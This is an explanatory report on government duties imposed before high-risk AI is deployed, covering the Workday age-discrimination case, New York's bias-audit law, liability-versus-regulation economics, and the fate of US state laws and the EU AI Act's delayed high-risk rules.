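# Government requirements for safety steps before AI is deployed in high-risk uses

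## What a duty before deployment is, and why governments impose one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help employers choose whom to interview, banks decide whom to lend to, doctors read scans and police look for suspects. A mistake can deprive someone of a job, a home loan, their health or their liberty. Governments can wait until such harm happens and then make someone pay for it, or they can require companies to look for the danger and reduce it before anyone uses the system.

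For most software, governments have waited until after release to intervene. In the 2020s several of them began to impose requirements that apply before deployment. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the broadest set, and some US states and cities passed narrower ones. By December 2026 the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk uses, and Colorado had repealed its own before they took effect. Meanwhile, the US federal government had moved towards testing the most capable models before their release.

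In law and economics, an *ex-ante duty* is a legal duty that a company must meet before it sells or uses a system, whether or not harm ever occurs. *Ex-post liability* is legal responsibility that arises only after harm, through lawsuits or penalties. In road traffic, for example, drivers must obey the speed limit even if they never hit anyone, but they can be sued for damages only after a crash.

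### A lawsuit after rejection, a test before use

Workday, a US company, sells personnel software. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer on a scale from "strong" to "low". Since 2017, Derek Mobley has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and he says he was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability.

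The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that, on the age claim, Mobley has to show a significant disparity against older applicants, identify the practice behind it and prove that the practice caused it. He does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. The order, issued in May 2025, allowed him to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join. HR Dive (2026) reported that in March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring this kind of claim.

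More than 15,000 people have since joined the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge in November 2026 to break up the group, arguing that for the overwhelming majority there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It also pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company do not record it. The hearing is in March 2027. Workday denies the allegations and may be right, but nearly four years into the case no court has decided whether the software treats older people worse, and employers have kept using it.

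New York City instead requires a check before the tool is used. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated hiring tool unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that the employer must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The employer must have the audit figures before using the tool on applications, so the check doesn't depend on a rejected candidate suspecting the software, finding a lawyer and reconstructing what happened.

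Testing before deployment has limits too. The city's audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so it would not have tested the central claim in Mobley's case. An advance test finds only the problems its designers thought to look for, whereas a plaintiff can bring any claim the law recognises. A duty also needs someone to enforce it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, in a December 2025 review, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how officials handled complaints.

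The two routes also apply to different companies. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name; US laws usually call it the developer. A *deployer* uses the system in its own work, as an employer, bank or hospital does. Mobley sued the provider, Workday, while New York's duty binds the deployers. Each can blame the other. Workday says it is a vendor that made none of the decisions at issue, because each customer turns on the features, configures them and decides whom to reject. The customers did not build the software and cannot easily examine how it works. Lawmakers who impose a duty before deployment therefore have to decide in advance what each must do.

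### The five parts of an ex-ante regime

Every pre-deployment regime needs a *trigger*, which determines which systems it covers. The trigger may be a use, such as hiring, credit, medicine or policing, or it may be a model's capabilities, whoever uses it. The *duty* is the work required, such as testing or a written analysis of who could get hurt. The *check* is how the company, a private auditor or a public agency verifies that someone has done the work. A *power to stop* lets an authority keep a system off the market or remove it later. The *sanction* is the penalty for a company that does not comply.

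In New York, the trigger is the use of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The duty is to have the software audited, publish the audit and give the required notices. An outside auditor checks the software, and city officials follow up complaints. No official approves the software beforehand, but employers may not lawfully use it without an audit. The penalty for breaking the rules is a fine. A regime can be strict in some parts and weak in others, and a demanding duty may change very little if nobody checks compliance.

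Governments imposed duties of this kind on other industries before AI. US drug makers must run specified tests before the Food and Drug Administration will approve a new medicine, and they remain liable afterwards if it injures patients. Aviation authorities certify an airliner's design before it may carry passengers. Some AI products already face a similar requirement because regulators clear them as medical devices.

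### When liability is enough

A duty before deployment costs money in every case, including the many in which nothing would have gone wrong. An alternative is to let companies act as they see fit and make them pay for any harm they cause. A company that knows it will have to pay in full already has a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost, and no official has to tell it which ones those are.

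The standard analysis of when a duty before deployment works is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It compares liability and regulation on four conditions.

The first is whether the company or the authority understands the risk better. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), uses the example of a man who cuts down a tree in his garden. No agency could know as much as he does about the chance that the tree will hit his neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to leave the decision to him and hold him responsible. With toxic chemicals, the agency may know more, because judging the danger takes medical or ecological expertise that an agency can gather more easily than a single firm.

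The threat of a lawsuit also deters a firm too little if the firm could cause harm far beyond its assets. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it will ignore the harm it could not pay for. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

It also matters whether the company can avoid being sued. Victims may not know what hurt them, as with a cancer that appears decades after exposure, or the harm may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worth suing. Hiring software looks like a clear case. A rejected applicant usually gets a short email, cannot tell whether an algorithm or a recruiter made the choice, and has lost a chance at a job that might have gone to someone else anyway. Workday's argument that most of the 15,000 cannot show that its AI scored them illustrates this difficulty, whatever its legal merit.

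The last condition is administrative cost. Liability has an advantage here because courts are needed only when harm occurs, while inspectors and auditors have to be paid regardless. If the fear of lawsuits made everyone careful enough to prevent all harm, the liability system would cost nothing to run. In practice it is expensive. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the parties and the courts spend a dollar or more on the process for every dollar a victim receives.

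Differences in knowledge and administrative cost therefore tend to favour liability, while the risk that a company cannot pay damages or will escape suit favours regulation. AI has features that favour each approach. The developer of a hiring tool knows its design far better than any agency does. But it may know little about how the tool treats older applicants until it runs a test, and it has little reason to run one if nobody can sue successfully. Shavell's model allows for a similar case, in which an authority knows about a danger that companies underestimate and cannot easily convey what it knows. Liability then works even less well, because a company will not guard against a risk it does not see.

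### The same precaution in different firms

For example, suppose an AI system could cause $10 million of harm, and a precaution that costs $100,000 would lower the chance of that harm from 2% to 0.5%. On average, the precaution would prevent $150,000 of damage (1.5% of $10 million). Society would gain $50,000 after the cost of the precaution, so the firm ought to take it.

Whether it will is another matter. In Shavell's model a firm picks the level of care *x* that makes its own total cost as small as possible:

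*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *x* is what the firm spends on care and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises. The chance that the victim sues is *q*, the harm is *h*, and the firm's assets are *y*. The last term means that the firm pays the harm or everything it has, whichever is smaller. For society, the same sum would contain just *h*.

A firm with assets of $4 million can lose no more than that. The precaution reduces its expected loss by 1.5% of $4 million, or $60,000, but costs $100,000, so the firm skips it. A rich firm that victims sue successfully only half the time also skips it, because its expected saving is half of $150,000, or $75,000. Both firms are acting lawfully and have calculated their own costs correctly, but part of the harm falls on someone else.

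A legal rule that makes every firm take the precaution corrects both cases, but it also applies to firms that pose less danger. If the most harm a system could do is $2 million, the precaution prevents $30,000 of damage on average and costs $100,000, so the rule wastes $70,000 each time it applies to such a firm.

| Situation | Average damage or liability avoided | Cost of the precaution | Result |
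|---|---|---|---|
| Society, harm of $10 million | $150,000 | $100,000 | Worth taking |
| Firm with assets of $4 million, liability only | $60,000 | $100,000 | Firm skips it |
| Solvent firm, successfully sued half the time, liability only | $75,000 | $100,000 | Firm skips it |
| Firm whose possible harm is $2 million, uniform rule | $30,000 | $100,000 | Firm must take it, at a loss to society |

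With these numbers, the precaution is worth its cost only where the possible harm exceeds about $6.7 million. An authority that knew each firm's risk would apply the rule only above that line, but one that doesn't has to go by the average. If half the firms could cause $10 million of harm and half $2 million, the average is $6 million, and a rule for all of them costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. If three quarters could cause $10 million, the average rises to $8 million, and the same rule prevents more harm than it costs. The rule's value therefore depends heavily on which firms it covers. Legislators who limit a rule to "high-risk" systems are trying to sort firms by danger without inspecting each one, and the more accurately they do so, the less the rule wastes.

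Regulation is one of several ways to correct these incentives. If victims win only half the time, courts could double the damages to $20 million, which would give the rich firm the right incentive again. This would not change the incentive of the firm with $4 million, which could not pay even the original sum. For such firms, Shavell lists remedies besides safety rules, such as requiring a minimum level of assets to do business.

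### Why most dangerous activities have both

Drug makers and firms that handle toxic waste face both liability and regulation, which the comparison so far has treated as alternatives. Shavell showed why using both can make sense. Suppose the law sets a minimum standard but still holds firms that meet it liable for harm. Firms that pose a greater danger than the minimum was meant for will do more than it requires, because they still have lawsuits to fear. The authority can then set a lower minimum, which spares low-risk firms some needless expense.

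His numerical example illustrates the size of this effect. Firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and a regulator who knows only that range would do best to make each firm spend $86.12 on care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone works better than this rule, but liability combined with a required minimum of $70 works best. If assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of suit to 50%, liability is too weak to help, and the regulator should return to requiring $86.12 and rely on the rule.

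Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that firms are poor or that victims fail to sue. They studied negligence, the form of liability in which an injurer pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. The problem is that a firm has to choose its precautions before it learns the court's standard.

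That uncertainty can lead a firm to take too much care or too little. Extra care saves a firm money by making accidents rarer, and it also lowers the chance that a court will find the firm negligent. If the firm has a fairly good idea of the standard, a little more care is enough to meet it safely, so the firm tends to take more care than is efficient. If it has hardly any idea, a little more care barely changes its odds in court and it may avoid liability with less, so it tends to take too little. In the working paper that preceded the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody could say what courts would demand, and car accidents as an example of settled expectations.

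A legal minimum helps in the uncertain case because it raises the level of care at firms that would otherwise do too little, but it makes matters worse where firms already do too much. In the original analysis, a minimum that helps should generally be set below the socially best level of care, since firms that fear liability will do more than it requires. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later pointed out that this argument needs one further, mild assumption. D'Antoni and Tabbach's *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes a separate case for using both liability and regulation where money cannot fully compensate the victim, as after a death or a serious injury.

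The law on AI is still unsettled, which makes AI more like genetic engineering in the 1980s than like driving. Judges are still deciding basic questions, such as whether the vendor of a hiring tool can be liable when its customers reject applicants, and firms have few rulings to show how much testing a court would consider enough. On this reasoning, a modest legal minimum, with lawsuits still possible against firms that meet it, looks better than either regulation or lawsuits alone. But this result assumes, as Kolstad and his co-authors acknowledged, that the authority sets the minimum correctly and always enforces it. New York's experience with hiring tools suggests that this is a large assumption.

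### Acting early or waiting

These models leave out time. They assume that either the firm or the authority can already estimate the danger, but with a new technology, perhaps nobody can yet.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, it is still easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A legislature that writes detailed duties early will probably guard against some of the wrong things. If it waits for lawsuits to reveal the problem, a product may be widely used before a court rules on it, as with Workday's software, which more than 11,500 organisations use. Collingridge advised preferring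 choices that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes come to light early and cost little to correct.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the US policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should first have to show that serious harm will follow. He says that if innovators must prove safety in advance, governments will base policy on the worst cases anyone can imagine, and society will lose the benefits of products that never appear, a loss nobody can measure. He would leave problems that do arise to the courts, under the ordinary law of accidents, contracts, fraud and discrimination. He accepts restrictions in advance for threats that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

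The cost he describes is real. The low-risk firm wastes $70,000, and some such firms never launch a product because they cannot afford the precaution. Critics of AI duties in particular add practical objections, such as the immaturity of the tests. But his remedy relies on lawsuits, so it works only when the victim can discover the harm, prove its cause and find a defendant who can pay. Someone injured by a faulty product they own can often do all three. An applicant whom software may have ranked too low is much less likely to succeed, and if a system did more damage than its maker is worth, winning in court would recover only part of the loss.

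## How governments moved from voluntary promises to legal duties, and partly back

Governments began with voluntary principles for AI. In April 2019 an expert group working for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and fairness. A month later the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, endorsed a similar list, and many companies wrote their own. Firms that ignored such principles faced no inspections or penalties, and the wording was so broad that they could usually claim to have followed them.

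In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a binding law modelled on EU product-safety rules, under which the manufacturer of a lift or a toy must show that the product meets legal requirements before selling it. The proposal would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and require providers of AI for hiring, credit, policing and similar uses to assess the risks and test their systems before sale. Most other software would face few duties or none. The Commission also wanted a single EU law so that companies would not have to comply with 27 national ones.

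The draft EU AI Act classified systems by their intended use, so general-purpose models did not clearly fit. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament and the member states' governments added separate duties for these models. The final act therefore bases duties on both use and capability.

### Promises and reports in Washington

The United States had no comparable bill near passage, so the White House asked companies to make voluntary promises. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test new models before release, partly through outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect the models from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market,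 and no agency checked whether companies kept them. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with an executive order, an instruction to the federal government that needs no vote in Congress. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time, had to tell the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. The company did not have to pass a test, and the order gave no official the power to stop a release. The order also led to rules that, from December 2024, required federal agencies to test any AI system they used that affected people's rights or safety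 and write an impact assessment, or stop using it.

President Trump revoked the order, and with it the reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he issued an order that, as the law firm Moore & Van Allen notes, called for a federal action plan to strengthen American dominance in AI. The duties on federal agencies survived in altered form. Guidance from April 2025 still requires agencies to test AI and complete an impact assessment before using it in decisions classed as high-impact.

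### Two laws and two vetoes

In 2024 the EU and Colorado each passed a statute, which is harder to undo than an executive order. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, and the member states' governments followed in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but was to apply in stages: the bans from February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the high-risk rules from August 2026.

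Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first broad US state law on AI in consequential decisions. Its sponsor, the Democratic Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills that other states could copy. According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), Connecticut's governor announced a veto just as Colorado's bill neared its final votes. Rodriguez went ahead alone, and the bill passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22.

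The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, review their systems every year, tell people when AI was involved in a decision and let them appeal it. Developers had to document the risks of discrimination for their customers and report any significant risk they discovered to the attorney general. The attorney general's office testified that even this law did not contain enough guardrails.

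Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, had the opposite worry. He signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", warning of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state rules that would deter competition. He asked legislators to refine the law before it took effect in February 2026, and he hoped that Congress would replace it with a national one. Within a month he, the attorney general and Rodriguez promised to revise it. Their proposed changes, made almost two years before the repeal, included a shift from disclosure in advance to investigation by the attorney general after the fact.

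That summer, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to the largest and most expensive models, whatever people used them for. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

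Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. This would be a strong objection to a law about hiring or credit, where a small model can do as much damage as a big one, but it is weaker against a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, since a model able to help with a cyberattack is dangerous whatever its advertised purpose. Newsom later seems to have accepted model size as a trigger, since in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law that also singles out developers by the computing power they use.

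Virginia's HB 2094 was a use-based bill much like Colorado's, with a duty of reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025, six months after Newsom had faulted a capability-based bill for ignoring how AI is used. Youngkin said the Virginia bill would reduce jobs and investment in the state, that its framework was too rigid for such a fast-moving industry, and that small firms without legal departments would suffer most. He added that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection already applied to AI.

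### The EU moves its deadlines

The European retreat began with delays to the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the high-risk rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's competitiveness had shaped the Commission's economic agenda, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

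On 19 November 2025 the Commission changed course and proposed what became the Digital Omnibus on AI. It wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the standards being ready. The rules would apply to listed uses, such as hiring and credit, six months after the Commission decided that companies had enough support, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, after twelve months. If it never made that decision, the rules would apply to listed uses on 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

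Parliament and the governments rejected this mechanism and wrote the two final deadlines into the law as fixed dates. This lets companies know their deadlines without waiting for the Commission to act, but it also rules out an earlier start. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or the EU will have to pass another delay.

Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026. Mondaq (2026), a publisher of legal commentary, reported that they missed that date because they still disagreed about the products covered by Annex I, the AI Act's list of EU product-safety laws. In May they reached an agreement that treats machinery differently. The Commission will add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law instead of applying the AI Act's high-risk rules to machines directly.

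Accounts of the law give different adoption dates because adoption took several formal steps. According to the Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents the governments, approved it on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, which is its official date. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun.

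| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The legislators' two main reasons for the delay, given in the preamble, were that standards and guidance were late and that the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late too. They argued that starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive without enough benefit to justify it. This argument has some merit. A provider that has to guess what "accurate enough" means may pay for the wrong tests, and without a functioning authority nobody would check the result.

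But the delay will have effects long after 2027. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. Under the clarified wording, a system counts as on the market once one unit has been lawfully sold. If a provider sells the first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. By moving the start date, the EU therefore gave companies 16 more months to release systems that may never have to comply. Software that its makers update often will lose this exemption sooner, though much depends on how authorities interpret a significant change.

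More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions had opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, which also covered data protection, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. On AI, they objected that people would go longer without protection in decisions about their jobs, benefits or treatment by the police. They also opposed a plan to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall within a listed area but that the providers themselves judge not to be high-risk. Without registration, regulators and the public could not easily find out who had claimed this exemption.

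They won part of that argument. The final law keeps the register, although providers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons. The legislators also added two bans that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans if it sells a system made for the purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. So the EU was willing to add restrictions in the same law that postponed the high-risk rules, at least where the harm was already visible and few companies would defend the product.

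### Washington turns against the states

In the United States, states had been regulating AI in the absence of federal legislation, and the Trump administration wanted them to stop. It preferred to do this through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a draft order leaked on 20 November 2025, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. Congress again failed to pass one, as it had failed to do earlier in the year, and Trump signed the order on 11 December.

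An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one works indirectly. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order sets up a Justice Department task force to sue states and tells officials to identify state laws that require ideological bias or make models alter truthful outputs. States with such laws could lose certain federal funds, including money for broadband. The order also calls for a national framework that would override these laws, but only Congress can enact one. Moore & Van Allen list the areas that the framework should leave to the states, including child safety and the states' own use of AI.

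The order singled out Colorado's law on the ground that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. This could happen if a lender's model correctly predicts that one group repays less often, because a legal duty to equalise outcomes could make its predictions less accurate. But it is also common for a model to be less accurate for one group because it learned from poor data, and a duty to find and fix that problem would make its output more accurate. Distinguishing between these cases requires testing the system.

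### How Colorado's law ended

By then Colorado had already postponed its law. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and Polis asked them to try again in an August special session called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a deal between consumer advocates and the technology industry seemed close on a Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez gave up and rewrote his bill so that it only delayed the law, from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

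Representative Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of the bill, took her name off it and urged colleagues to vote against the delay. She said the big technology companies did not want to accept any liability. The industry had argued since 2024 that heavy reporting duties would scare entrepreneurs away from Colorado. Both accounts can be true, because a law that assigns responsibility for discrimination has to put the burden on some company, and developers and deployers each had reason to prefer that it fall on the other.

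Polis set up a working group, which delivered a new framework in March 2026. StateScoop reported in late April that legislators had still not introduced a bill based on it, with the session due to end in mid-May.

On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) describes six constitutional claims. xAI argued that the law burdened AI development and forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also challenged an exemption for differential treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

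The federal government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. In its announcement, the Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because a company required to prevent even unintended disparities will adjust its system by race or sex, which is itself discrimination. The exemption for diversity measures gives this argument some support. The argument applies less to the duties to examine a system and document its risks, because a company can do both without treating any applicant differently.

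No judge has ruled on these arguments. Weiser agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved a pause on 27 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the pause shields companies from investigation and penalties for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. In effect, this postponed the law a second time, with no fixed end date.

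The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that senators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It repealed the 2024 law before any of that law's duties had applied and replaced it with a narrower one from 1 January 2027. Rodriguez, who sponsored both, said his first attempt "was pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

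xAI's lawsuit probably hastened the repeal vote, but the governor had wanted changes since the day he signed the act, and his working group had produced the new framework before xAI sued. The lawsuit is often cited as a cause of the repeal, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) lists it alongside pressure from industry.

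| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Impact assessments and annual reviews | Yes | Dropped |
| Notices to the attorney general about discrimination risks | Yes | Dropped |
| Developer's technical documentation for deployers | Yes | Kept, with less required |
| Notice to people that a system is in use | Yes | Kept |
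| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Kept, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data and human review | Yes | Kept, with review only where commercially reasonable |

The new law still covers decisions on jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters, but it no longer requires anyone to check a system for discrimination before using it. Developers must describe *known* limitations and risks, so a developer that has never tested its tool for bias may have little to disclose. The developer's customers can comply by telling applicants about the tool and explaining the result to those they reject.

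The notices could still make it easier to sue under existing discrimination law. An applicant who receives one no longer has to guess whether software influenced a rejection, which removes one of the obstacles Derek Mobley's fellow plaintiffs face in the Workday case. The law also divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault, and it voids contract terms that shift responsibility for discrimination onto the other party. However, it does not create a new right to sue. An explanation of one rejection also does not show whether a tool disadvantages older applicants as a group, which requires data on many applicants.

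Even these lighter duties may start without enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation first. The court's pause also covers any law that replaces SB 24-205. Under the judge's order, xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the state's implementing rules to request an injunction, though Davis Wright Tremaine expected the request by 11 June. The attorney general proposed those rules on 11 August and, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, took comments until at least 26 October. The court docket showed no request from xAI by mid-November. Unless the court changes its order, a company that breaks the new law in early January 2027 will probably face no penalty.

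### Opposite directions in 2026

As legislators loosened the duties that depend on how AI is used, pressure on developers of the most capable models grew. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, it kept its duties for general-purpose models in place, and the omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office new powers to fine companies that build AI systems on their own models. In the United States, California and New York passed laws for frontier developers in 2025, and an executive order of June 2026 moved the federal government towards testing the most capable models before release.

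Part of the explanation may be who has to comply. Rules on hiring or credit reach thousands of employers and lenders, many of them small, and governors of both parties worried about the cost to those businesses. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. The dangers also differ. An administration that regards anti-discrimination duties as ideological can still want to know whether a new model could help an enemy attack American computer networks.

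The administration continued to campaign against the use-based state laws. In July 2026, a month after the order on frontier models, it published a new proposal against state AI rules. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the proposal specifically mentions Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

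## How the EU decides which uses are high-risk

The rules that the EU postponed will bind only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The provider makes that classification itself before it sells the system, and no authority has to approve the answer. Article 6 of the Act sets out the criteria, which work as a series of questions:

1. Is it an AI system as the Act defines the term? If not, the high-risk rules do not apply.
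2. Is it a product under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and does that law require an outside body to assess the product? If so, it is high-risk.
3. If not, does its intended purpose match one of the uses in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants? If it doesn't, the system is not high-risk.
4. If it does, does one of four exceptions apply? If so, and if the system does not profile people, it escapes the high-risk rules. Otherwise it is high-risk.

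Several of these questions depend on vague terms, so the Act told the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reported that a draft was not published until 19 May. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) fill more than 150 pages, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called them the most detailed material the Commission had published on the subject. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. The draft's examples are the best available guide to how authorities will read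 the law, but they could still change.

The definition of an AI system leaves some software out. It covers only a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, and the European Commission stresses that not every automated decision-making program does this. A filter that uses a human-written rule to reject every applicant without a driving licence probably falls outside the definition. A crude points formula that a manager typed into a spreadsheet probably does too, although it could unfairly reject as many people as a trained model.

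### Products and their safety components

Annex I lists EU laws on the safety of products such as toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) calls this the product safety route. An AI system is high-risk by this route only if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product. The law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which a notified body examines whether the product meets the legal requirements. A notified body is an independent organisation authorised by a member state.

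Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Products that meet these European technical standards are presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission gives toys as an example. A toy that would otherwise need assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, stays high-risk even if its maker uses this option, because the choice of procedure does not change the danger. The 2026 amendment confirms that manufacturers keep the option.

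A component can count as a safety component if it has a safety function, such as monitoring gas concentrations and shutting equipment down, or if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the provider built it to do. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety function, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only learns when the family is at home and adjusts the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would just mean a cold house or a higher bill.

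The Digital Omnibus on AI was meant to narrow this definition. The legislators argued in its preamble that the old wording risked classing more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. They added a sentence under which a component has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the preamble, this excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance.

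But the European Union did not change the other half of the definition, which covers failures that endanger people. A system that times the closing of lift doors for efficiency still meets the definition if a malfunction could injure a passenger. The Commission's draft, based on the old definition, had already described a safety function in almost the same terms as the new sentence. The amendment therefore seems to settle a point of interpretation more than it excludes any large group of products. Manufacturers may argue that the preamble's list should also limit the part about failures, but nothing in the definition supports that.

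The amendment made a larger change to the treatment of machinery, moving it from Section A of the annex to Section B. For Section A products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, providers must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, manufacturers face similar requirements only through the laws governing those products. However, a camera system that stops a factory robot when someone comes near is still high-risk under Article 6.

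The Commission must set the AI requirements for machinery by delegated act, a form of rule it can adopt without a full legislative procedure. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. The French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP notes that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need one assessment for the AI component and another for the whole machine. However, if the Commission is late, as it was with the guidelines, machines containing AI will for a time face only the general machinery rules.

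### Eight areas and a closed list of uses

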